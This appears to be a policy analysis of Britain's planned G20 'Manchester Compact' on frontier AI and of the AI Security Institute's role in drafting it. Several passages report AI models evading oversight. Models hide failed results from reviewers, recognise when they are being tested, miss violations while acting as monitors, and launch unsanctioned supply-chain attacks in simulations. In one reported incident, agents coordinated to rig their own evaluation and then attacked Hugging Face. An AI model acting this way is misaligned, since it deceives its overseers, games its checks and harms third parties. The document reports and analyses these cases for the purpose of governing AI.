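There is little evidence that the refusal harmed Britain much abroad. No foreign government or negotiator appears to have publicly cited it in 2025 or 2026 as a reason to distrust Britain on AI. Most of the criticism came from British charities, researchers and members of the House of Lords. According to Parallel Parliament, for example, Lord Clement-Jones asked in April 2025 whether the government was "going backwards" after Bletchley and Seoul, and Vallance replied that it was not. Among scholars, Tasioulas and colleagues come closest to criticising Britain, but they blame the leading democracies together for failing to agree on a shared approach.

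The refusal may have done little damage because few people valued the statement. According to CSIS, some European officials were so disappointed by the lack of results that they considered asking for an end to the summits. The United States also drew much of the attention. Diplomats may have complained in private, and the French had the most reason to.

The refusal could matter more once Britain circulates its own text. Any delegation that dislikes the Manchester Compact can ask whether it meets the standard Britain set in Paris, and vague clauses on incident reporting or human control would be easy to criticise. Britain will also be negotiating with 13 G20 countries that signed the Paris statement. Some of them are likely to want the statement's language on inclusion, sustainability and the UN in the new text, and Britain would then have to explain which parts it can accept.

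## What is Britain proposing for its 2027 G20 presidency?

The British government has published four principles for the Manchester Compact and promised technical standards, but no draft of the compact has appeared yet. The G20 can produce a text quickly but cannot make law, so the compact's value will depend on how precise a wording the other members will accept.

### From the UN speech to the compact

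Burnham set out the idea to reporters in New York in September 2026, on the eve of the UN General Assembly and two months after becoming prime minister. He said Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China suited it to lead on AI, and that its expertise could help make it an "honest broker", Stanciuc reported. Burnham also said he did not want to become a "doom-monger", and planned to assure President Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

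In *PM speech at UNGA* (Burnham, 2026), the prime minister told the UN General Assembly that "Britain is back" after the disruption of Brexit, and recalled that London had hosted the Assembly's first meeting. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In support, he listed Britain's alliance with America, its ties to the EU, its work with China, India and Brazil, and its membership of the Security Council, the Commonwealth and the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries.

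Connections like these help a convenor get people to attend, but they are weaker evidence that the other members would accept Britain as drafter. Hours before the speech, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham also used the speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States, which fits poorly with the role of neutral broker.

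Burnham named the proposal and set out most of its content on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Controlling AI would be the main goal of the British presidency, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and the G20 would sign the compact at its November 2027 summit. By the time of the hearing, Burnham had a letter from AISI warning that AI capabilities could outrun human oversight.

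In New York in September, Burnham spoke of the "transparency and access" that governments need in order to prepare. By November his main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. An agreement covering this is harder to draft, because the activity takes place inside a few companies before there is any product to regulate.

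### The four guardrails

The Prime Minister's Office describes each guardrail in a single clause, so the duties in this table are inferences about what the words would require in practice.

| Guardrail | Developers would have to | Governments would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Test whether models do as intended, monitor them, and keep a working way to stop them | Define a dangerous failure and decide who can order a stop |
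| Openness about risk | Disclose the dangers they know of and report incidents quickly | Set a deadline, receive the reports, and warn the public and other states |
| Independent checks | Give outside experts access to models and safety records | Choose the experts and accept results from other countries |
| Public benefit | Screen users and protect models from theft | Support uses in science and medicine, and act against misuse |

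Human control is the most important of the four and the hardest to define. Burnham told MPs that he wanted it "at every level" of AI development. Taken literally, that would cover the AI systems that companies use to write code and run experiments. A company could claim to comply because a person approves each training run, even if AI did all the work leading up to it. The compact would have to specify how much human involvement is enough, which the Bletchley signatories never tried to do.

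Incident reporting is much closer to ready to draft. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government plans to pass, would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. An AI clause could also set a threshold, a deadline and a recipient for reports. The threshold is the difficult part, because regulators would badly want to know about a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory, even if it has hurt nobody. According to Hits Radio, a House of Commons committee planned to ask AI companies this autumn whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour and loss of control.

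On independent checks, the Prime Minister's Office wrote that experts "can" examine how developers manage risks, which could mean a legal right of access or only an invitation. Burnham is offering AISI's help with evaluations and asking companies to cooperate, though officials have threatened legislation if developers do not give Britain full visibility of new models. An international text would also have to specify whose experts qualify. A company might accept a British tester but refuse a Russian one, and it would be hard for a G20 rule to favour some members' experts over others'.

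The public benefit guardrail combines an aspiration that any government could endorse, building AI "for science and medicine", with a more demanding security duty, keeping it from "bad actors". Applied strictly, that duty would restrict open release, for example, because a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot later take it back from criminals. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (Reuters, 2026) summarised the guardrail as maximising AI's benefits while managing its risks. If the negotiators settle for wording that loose, the guardrail will add nothing to the Bletchley Declaration.

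AISI has promised to publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. It does not seem to have done so by 5 December. Even if it publishes on time, the other delegations will have only days to read the standards. The paper will be the first good evidence of how Britain drafts international AI standards, and in particular of whether it is willing to propose a threshold for dangerous models.

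### How the G20 would handle a British draft

The G20 exists to discuss global economic and financial problems, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) notes. Finance ministers have met in this format since 1999 and leaders since 2008. The presidency chooses the priorities and schedules the meetings. Because the G20 has no secretariat, the presiding country's civil servants do that work, so staff support for the compact will end with Britain's presidency.

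The country holding the G20 presidency customarily works with the previous and next holders. For Britain these are the United States and South Korea, which is due to preside in 2028. South Korea co-hosted the second AI summit with Britain and is a natural partner for any follow-up.

The country holding the presidency also decides which non-members attend. Trump stretched this power in November 2025 by announcing that South Africa, a full member, would not be invited to the Miami summit. Only 19 of the UN's 193 member states have their own seats in the G20. The EU and the African Union represent roughly 77 more, which leaves about half of the world's governments unrepresented. Britain could invite some of them as guests, but guests have no formal say over the final text.

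The sherpas meet through the year while working groups and ministers prepare texts on their own subjects. The hardest bargaining usually comes at the end. In 2023 the Indian sherpa, Amitabh Kant, counted more than 200 hours of talks, 300 bilateral meetings and 15 drafts before members agreed on how to describe the war in Ukraine. The New Delhi text was softer on Russia than the declaration from Bali a year earlier. India led the drafting throughout, but it got agreement only by giving up wording that most members had accepted before.

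Consensus is a custom in the G20, and past presidencies have found ways around a single objector:

- At Hamburg in 2017, Germany let the United States state its own position on the Paris climate agreement, while the other members called that agreement irreversible.
- At Bali in 2022, the leaders recorded that "most members" condemned the war in Ukraine.
- At Johannesburg in 2025, South Africa secured a declaration although the United States boycotted the summit and Argentina refused to endorse the text.

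These devices would keep Britain from ending its presidency without a result. They would be much less useful for an AI agreement than for a statement of principle about a war, because rules on frontier models achieve little if the countries where companies build those models don't join.

The G20 is also not set up to make treaties. It has no legal personality, no procedure for signature and ratification, and no court or inspectorate. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, points out that it cannot compel anybody or create a regulator, but that national governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. That helps explain why the United States, which holds the 2026 presidency, has pressed members not to set up new AI bodies. If the Miami declaration included a sentence against new institutions, Britain would start at a disadvantage, because delegations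 generally find it easier to repeat agreed wording than to reverse it.

### The precedent of April 2009

Gordon Brown was the last British prime minister to chair the G20, and Burnham hopes to follow Brown's model. Politico made the comparison in an analysis that the Greek news site Enikos summarised in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a headline that means "coalition of the willing" for AI. Brown hosted the leaders in London on 2 April 2009, six months after the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They promised $1.1 trillion for the world economy:

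- $500 billion to treble the lending resources of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)
- $250 billion in new IMF reserve assets, shared among all its members
- $250 billion to support trade finance
- at least $100 billion in extra lending by development banks

They also agreed to regulate large hedge funds, act against tax havens, and turn an existing forum of regulators into a stronger Financial Stability Board with more members. France and Germany refused to promise the new stimulus spending Brown wanted, and part of the headline sum was money that governments had already pledged.

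British officials drafted the leaders' statement from a detailed plan of action that the leaders had agreed on in Washington the previous November. Four working groups had since developed the plan. Canada and India led the group on regulation, Germany and Mexico the one on market integrity, Australia and South Africa the one on the IMF, and Indonesia and France the one on the World Bank and other development banks. Eight other members had therefore helped shape the content before Britain wrote the final version. This is the part of Brown's method that Burnham could most easily copy. If India or Brazil led a working group on incident reporting, for example, it would be harder to dismiss the result as a British text.

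The most famous drafting dispute in London concerned tax havens. France wanted the leaders to endorse a list of them prepared by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. China objected, partly on behalf of Hong Kong and Macau. According to press accounts at the time, President Obama brokered the solution, in which the leaders only "note" that the OECD had published a list. Even at Britain's most successful G20 summit, the chair needed help from the most powerful member to reach agreement.

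Most of the promises produced results. The IMF issued the new reserve assets that August, the Financial Stability Board began work within months, and in 2010 regulators agreed on tougher capital rules for banks. None of this required a new treaty. The board still has no legal power over its members, yet governments take its work seriously. Stan reports that the board's chair recently told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

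The 2009 London summit is an encouraging precedent for the format, but conditions then were far more favourable. Banks had already failed, trade was collapsing and every member was losing money, so a government that blocked agreement could expect to suffer for it. The worst harms from AI are still only forecast. The governments that would have to restrain their companies also hope to gain from leading in AI, and each may fear that the others will break an agreement.

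Brown could also assign tasks to existing institutions. The IMF could lend, and national regulators had legal authority over banks. No international body has comparable powers over AI developers, and many G20 governments lack such powers domestically. Britain is one of them, since Burnham wants an international agreement before a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when inaction does too much harm. The London summit fits this argument well. Burnham seems to be trying to create the same urgency without waiting for a disaster, and he told MPs that AI tools had enabled the recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. But an attack on one department in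 one country is unlikely to move Washington or Beijing as the fall of Lehman Brothers did. If the paper is right, Britain's most useful work in 2027 may be to have a good text ready for a crisis. The paper also devotes a chapter to how governments should prepare for one.

### What could Britain ask the others to adopt?

Britain has not said what legal form the compact should take. There are four main possibilities, and some of them could work together.

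| Route | Who would have to agree | Legal effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' declaration | All G20 members, or nearly all | None | Likely to be vague |
| Technical standards in an annex | The same members, after experts draft the standards | None until national regulators adopt them | Experts cannot settle political disputes |
| Agreement among willing states | Only the states that join | Binding or not, as they choose | Might not include the United States or China |
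| Mandate for UN treaty talks | A majority in the UN General Assembly | Binding only later, on states that join the treaty | Years of negotiation |

Kenddrick Chan and Chris Alden of LSE IDEAS, a foreign policy think tank, argued for a leaders' declaration on AI at the Johannesburg summit to show practical convergence in the G20. Four principles would fit easily into such a text. But Britain might get only a few paragraphs much like the ones it refused to sign in Paris.

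An annex of standards would be more useful. Enikos reports that Politico expects Britain's first task to be building consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI. Specialists could work out how to test a model or what an incident report should contain while the sherpas negotiated the declaration. The leaders' statement from the London summit similarly had two declarations annexed to it, one on regulation and one on funding.

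There is also a precedent for AI. Under Japan's presidency in 2019, G20 ministers attached a set of AI principles to their statement, and the leaders welcomed them at Osaka. Japan took the principles almost word for word from a text the OECD had adopted a few weeks earlier with American support. China and Russia accepted them even though neither belongs to the OECD. Britain has no such text to draw on for frontier AI. AISI's standards will be a British proposal, and the G20 would be more likely to accept them if testing institutes in other countries had helped write them.

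An agreement among willing states would avoid the problem of reaching consensus. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Storbritannia vil lede utvikling av globale KI-standarder* reports that more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, have joined an initiative for international control over AI that Norway and Finland launched during the UN week in September. Britain did not join, and Burnham promised only that its G20 plan would bring in initiatives like Norway's. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, called these countries Britain's "natural allies" and urged the government to join them and broker terms with the United States.

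Jones's suggestion is sensible because membership would give Britain supporters and a fallback text, but it would also make Britain look less neutral to governments outside the group. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a competing coalition, led by the United States, to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). If the US government took up that idea, a British coalition without the Americans would struggle to get the companies' attention.

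The G20 presidency can still help with this route. Brazil launched a Global Alliance against Hunger and Poverty at its 2024 summit and let countries outside the G20 join. 82 countries joined at the start. Britain could open the Manchester Compact for signature in the same way.

UN treaty talks would include every country and could lead to binding rules. The G20 cannot order them, but its members could promise to support a General Assembly resolution that starts them. Some British politicians want to go further. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, has called for a global treaty to pause the development of superintelligent AI. The pace of UN talks is discouraging, however. The General Assembly decided in December 2019 to negotiate a convention on cybercrime and took five years to adopt the text, which countries then still had to ratify.

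The most promising plan for Manchester is a short declaration with an annex of standards, open to countries outside the G20. The declaration would be simple for leaders to endorse, and regulators could use the standards. Governments could promise treaty talks later, once they had tried the standards and knew which ones they could enforce.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, another Chatham House assessment, argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against the loss of control, but that it needs the support of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. This is a fair judgement of a compact meant to govern frontier AI everywhere, but it is too strict for the annex, which could still be useful if a dozen countries adopted the same incident form.

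### Is November 2027 too late?

Britain takes over from the United States after the Miami summit and will have just under 50 weeks before the leaders arrive in Manchester on 27 November 2027. In that time it has to circulate a zero draft, hold several rounds of talks among sherpas, and get ministers to agree on any technical annex. This schedule is normal for a G20 declaration but very tight for new standards.

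Burnham warned on 30 November that waiting until the summit would be too slow to address the risks, Reuters reported. His worry follows from his own argument that AI may soon improve itself, which is hard to reconcile with waiting a year to discuss it. His views have changed quickly. Politico reported that he at first needed persuading to put a separate AI minister in the Cabinet, and Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expects that his timetable could shift dramatically too.

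The G20 can move faster when its members want to. Less than five months passed between the Washington and London summits, and in March 2020 Saudi Arabia convened the leaders by video within weeks of the pandemic spreading. Britain could call a similar meeting in the spring, or ask digital ministers to adopt rules on incident reporting by the summer and leave the harder question of human control for Manchester. Either plan would need a zero draft early in the new year, but the government gave no date for one in its November announcement.

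## Does the AI Security Institute's expertise give Britain authority over a text?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives Britain a good claim to write the technical parts of an agreement, such as definitions, test methods and reporting forms. It gives Britain much less say over who must follow the rules and what happens to those who break them, because test results can't settle those questions. AISI also depends on American companies for access to the models it tests, and in September 2026 Anthropic released a major model without giving AISI access beforehand.

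### A directorate without a statute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Sunak announced the institute at Bletchley that November. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said it would test advanced models, do research and share information, but would not be a regulator.

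In law AISI is only a directorate within a government department, with no statute of its own, so ministers could rename, merge or close it without a vote in Parliament. They moved it in July 2026, when Burnham broke up the science and technology department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. This puts it closer to the people who will draft the Manchester Compact.

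In 2025 the institute reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. No newer figures seem to be public. Its director, Henry de Zoete, was Britain's co-lead negotiator for the Seoul summit, so its leadership knows something about negotiating texts as well as testing models. Jade Leung moved from full-time chief technology officer to part-time vice-chair at the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

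The institute's name changed from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Loss of control remained part of its work. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The narrower remit suits an agreement on frontier AI, but leaves the institute with little to offer governments whose main concern is discrimination or unequal access.

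### Access by invitation

No British law requires a developer to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) a model. Companies do so voluntarily, and little is public about the detailed terms, such as how long the testers get. Whittaker describes how OpenAI and Anthropic worked with AISI and its American counterpart in 2025 to test the companies' safeguards, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Google DeepMind has a research agreement with AISI. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

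The arrangement soon looked much less secure. That same month the United States used an export control to cut foreign users off from Anthropic's top models. A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) complained that this kept out allied governments too. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although American testers had access. This was reportedly the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second Anthropic refusal within a month.

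The likely reason emerged in October. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI but had now dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. AISI kept some access and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that autumn. But other governments now know that Washington can interrupt the supply of evidence behind a British text.

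The institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, which also gives it a reason to be careful about what it recommends. A company that dislikes a proposed rule could send its next model late, or not at all. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

### What the tests have found

The institute's early results were mostly about what models can do. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, it found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The encyclopaedia entry *AI Security Institute* quotes the report's finding that models were outscoring PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts do laboratory work.

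AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete alone. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI first found this length doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. The length grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by more than five at the second, so a threshold that negotiators set in January could be badly out of date by the Manchester summit.

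The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete one. The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy. Its designers modelled the network on a properly secured company and left no deliberate way in, so a model has to find real weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both solved it. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not perform the same way.

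Besides testing what models can do, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has also started to measure what they do without being told to. In its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation, then watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise, for example by tampering with software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). Another AI model simulated the whole scenario, so no real systems were at risk.

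GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2 percent of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Two earlier OpenAI models carried out such attacks less often. The testers had turned off the filters meant to block attacks, so the figure measures what the model attempts and is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed in public use.

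Few governments could produce evidence like this. The Economist has called Britain the closest the world has to "an AI safety inspector", and the description is reasonable, although Britain needs AI companies' permission to inspect their models.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors presented their findings to Burnham in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They argued that companies increasingly use AI to build AI, and that oversight may not keep up.

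Much of their evidence on the first point comes from the companies. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary of the letter, OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Agents finish nearly half of the multi-hour research tasks without human help. At Anthropic, AI led 26 percent of research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The evaluation group METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

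The evidence on oversight is more worrying, and some of it comes from AISI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. In *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Faisal (2026) reports that the model suspected it was being examined in 85 percent of runs and hid failed results from reviewers. When testers used it to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19 percent of the known violations, and 51 percent when it could also read the other model's reasoning. This drop in performance with more information is a bad sign for the companies' plan to have AI supervise AI.

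People cannot easily take over this work. ai-monitor reports that about 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and that staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts an automated system had flagged. The most capable models also spend months in internal use before any government tester sees them.

According to The Straits Times, the directors believed, but were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

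If nobody has a dependable method for making a model behave as intended, the institute cannot write a test that would prove a model safe, but it can specify what developers should measure, record and disclose. In a British draft, a clause requiring developers to run certain tests and publish the results would therefore have an agreed meaning, unlike one saying that models "shall be safe".

AISI has some practice writing at that level of detail. In October it published guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). With the letter, it issued its *Technical primer* on what developers could do about self-improving AI and what evidence would help governments follow it.

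### The scientific report and the network of institutes

AISI also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN named representatives to its advisory panel. The report summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies.

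The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out on 3 February 2026. It found existing safeguards insufficient, partly because models can recognise tests and hide what they can do, according to Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore*. Shorter updates appear between editions. One from November 2025 counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier (*International AI Safety Report* (2025)).

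The report is probably Britain's best contribution to a future agreement, because negotiators from different countries can cite it without citing Britain. But in August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up its own 40-member scientific panel on AI, and governments that want the UN in charge will probably prefer to cite the panel.

AISI's other international channel is a network of similar government bodies, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They run joint tests and compare methods. In December 2025 they removed "safety" from the network's name, and Britain became its coordinator. The network could help Britain write a better draft, but neither China nor India was a founding member, so it could not represent the countries that will be hardest to convince.

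### From knowledge to authorship

The standard account of how experts shape international agreements comes from a 1992 article by the political scientist Peter Haas, *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes problems in that field, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

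On this theory, experts matter most when governments are uncertain. A minister who does not understand a problem cannot tell which policy would serve the country's interests, so asks experts. Their advice defines the problem and determines which solutions look sensible. If members of the same expert community advise several governments, those governments begin to want similar things, and an agreement becomes easier to reach.

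AI fits the first part of Haas's theory well, because governments are very uncertain about it and AISI's tests have changed what Burnham says in public. But the influence Haas described belongs to an international network. A national institute can be a leading member of that network without giving its government any special right to write the rules.

The protection of the ozone layer, one of Haas's own cases, is a warning that Britain's scientific expertise may not give it authority over a treaty. Scientists at the British Antarctic Survey provided the best evidence when they announced the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. The British government was still among the more reluctant in Europe during the negotiations that led to the Montreal Protocol two years later, partly because a large British company made the chemicals responsible. The United States and the UN Environment Programme did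 much more to shape the text.

In climate policy, governments formally separated assessing the science from writing the treaty. They created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science, and it produced its first report in 1990. That December the UN General Assembly set up a separate body of government negotiators to write a treaty. John Houghton, a British meteorologist, had led the IPCC's scientific working group, but Jean Ripert, a French diplomat, chaired the treaty talks.

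The resulting 1992 treaty commits countries to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but doesn't set a number for what counts as dangerous. Scientists could estimate the damage from each degree of warming, but only governments could decide how much was too much. They didn't put temperature limits into a treaty until 2015. AI negotiators have the same problem with the phrase "dangerous capability".

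Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which is slow but makes it harder for governments to reject the findings later. They approved a summary on 1.5 degrees of warming in October 2018, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait still refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report. The International AI Safety Report has no comparable government approval, so its writers are freer to say what they think, but no state has accepted its text line by line.

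AISI also does not meet Haas's requirement of shared standards for judging evidence. Safety institutes in different countries use different assessments, and some critics conclude that these tests cannot show whether a model is safe, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Agreeing on methods would be a useful project for 2027 whatever happens to the compact.

### A clause on incident reporting

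An enforceable version of Burnham's guardrail on incident reporting might read:

1. An incident is an event in which a frontier AI model enters a computer system without permission, evades its operator's controls, or helps a person cause serious harm. This applies in public use, internal use and testing. Events wholly inside a simulation do not count.
2. The operator shall notify the authority of the state where it is based within 24 hours of when it knew, or should have known, of the incident. It shall send a full account within 15 days.
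3. That authority shall, within a further 24 hours, inform every state where the incident has caused or threatens harm.
4. Each party shall penalise operators that fail to report. A party that fails to pass on a report shall explain itself in writing to the others.

| Choice | What testing expertise can settle | What only bargaining can settle |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Which behaviours are detectable, and how many reports each threshold would produce | Whether internal use counts, and how many false alarms are acceptable |
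| Who reports | Who holds the records needed to confirm an event | Whether military and other state-run models are exempt |
| To whom | Which details help a defender and which help an attacker | Which foreign governments see the report |
| How fast | How long a competent operator needs to confirm an event | Whether early warning is worth the cost to companies |
| If they do not | Whether the operator could have noticed sooner | Fines, publicity or nothing |

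An incident in July 2026 shows where such a clause would be difficult. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The UK Parliament later published a letter asking the government what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate.

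The attack is plainly an incident under the first paragraph. It is less clear whether the five days before it count, because everything happened inside OpenAI. AISI's testers could draw on their experience to replace the vague phrase "evades its operator's controls" with a list of observable events, such as messages between agents that should have been isolated, or changes to a model's own test scores.

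AISI's staff could also estimate how many reports to expect. If every automated alert counted as an incident, the 100,000 flagged transcripts at Anthropic would overwhelm any regulator, but if only events confirmed by a person counted, a company could reduce its total by reading fewer transcripts. AISI could take a random sample of alerts and estimate how many real incidents each rule would catch or miss. Whether to accept 100 false alarms for one early warning is a political question, and governments that host AI companies will probably answer it differently from those that don't.

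Excluding simulations from emergency reporting is also a political choice. If they counted, nearly three in ten of AISI's own runs with GPT-6 Astra would have triggered a report. Some governments may still want to know about a model that behaves this way, but a separate duty to publish test results would serve them better than an emergency notice.

The draft places the duty on operators because developers are not the only ones who lose control of models. AISI has published a report on an incident in its own cyber testing, so the clause would also bind the British government. That might help Britain in the negotiation, since it would be accepting the same duty it asks of others. The duty is harder to apply to openly downloadable models, because their developers cannot see what users do with them.

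The length of the reporting deadline matters less than when the period starts. If it started only when OpenAI knew of the attack, a company with poor monitoring would get extra time. Starting it when the company should have known would prevent this, but would require a standard for reasonable monitoring, which AISI is well placed to write. The length is easier to settle because negotiators can copy it from existing law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave large developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.

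The third paragraph would probably cause the most trouble. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so Britain would have had a right to a warning only if the attack threatened people or systems in Britain. Britain would want wider sharing, but the American government would not want to send Russia or China a description of a weakness in an American company's defences. According to The Straits Times, Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. The American government may therefore accept a duty to report to its own officials much more readily than a duty to tell foreigners.

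Governments have already accepted treaties that require them to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they took only five months to agree on a convention requiring a state to notify countries that a nuclear accident could affect. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a state applies a simple test to a disease outbreak, with four questions about matters such as severity and the risk of spread abroad. If at least two answers are yes, the state must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours.

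Specialists wrote much of the detail in both cases, and neither text fines a government that stays silent. The fourth paragraph is therefore the most likely to be cut. It would almost certainly be cut from a G20 declaration, and each "shall" would become "should".

### What the institute cannot see

The AI Security Institute knows American models best. It can test Chinese ones once their developers publish them for download, and has found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This is useful to a drafter because a threshold based on today's best American models would apply to openly available Chinese ones within the year.

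No Chinese developer appears to have given AISI an unreleased model, and it is hard to see why one would. The institute works with Britain's national security community, as Narayan told MPs in an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, and Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States. The letter's most important warning was about models in internal use. AISI has some evidence about such models from American companies and probably very little from Chinese ones, so a Chinese negotiator could object that Britain had written rules for laboratories it had never examined.

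Outsiders also find it hard to check the institute's work. AISI acknowledges in its research agenda that it cannot publish all its methods because they are sensitive (AI Security Institute). That is sensible, since a detailed description of a biological or cyber test could help an attacker, but a delegation asked to accept a threshold will want to see how the drafter arrived at it. Even British MPs have had trouble getting answers. In September a Commons committee complained that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later (UK Parliament).

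The AI Security Institute belongs to one government, which is now promoting a particular agreement. The institute's letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) appeared on the government's website about ten minutes after Burnham announced the compact. Nothing suggests that officials shaped the findings, and the directors stated their uncertainty openly, but a sceptical diplomat could still treat the letter as part of the campaign. The same findings would be harder to dismiss if they appeared in the International AI Safety Report.

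### Would sharing the expertise help?

Burnham is opening AISI's expertise to other countries, Faisal reports, which answers some of this. There is demand for that expertise. After the institute tested Claude Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it. She promised to publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

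The offer could substantially help governments without a testing body. A delegation that can run an evaluation, or at least read one critically, can judge a draft threshold for itself instead of relying on Britain, the United States or the companies. Some of the help is easy to give, since AISI's testing software, Inspect, has been free to download since 2024, and training officials would cost little compared with the institute's budget.

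AISI's most valuable asset is its early access to models, which Britain has no right to share. Companies grant it to a particular tester on particular terms, and Washington has shown that it can object. A country that accepted the British offer would get methods, training and perhaps summaries of results. If its officials wanted to check a finding about an unreleased American model, they would need permission from the company and probably from the American government.

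Britain would gain more trust by giving other countries some of the work of developing methods than by teaching them its own. If Brazilian or Indian officials learn to apply a threshold that AISI has already chosen, they gain skill but no influence over the text, and they may well see the offer as an attempt to recruit supporters. India could instead lead on testing models in languages other than English, for example, and Kenya, which is already in the network, could help decide what an incident report must contain to be useful to a country with few specialists.

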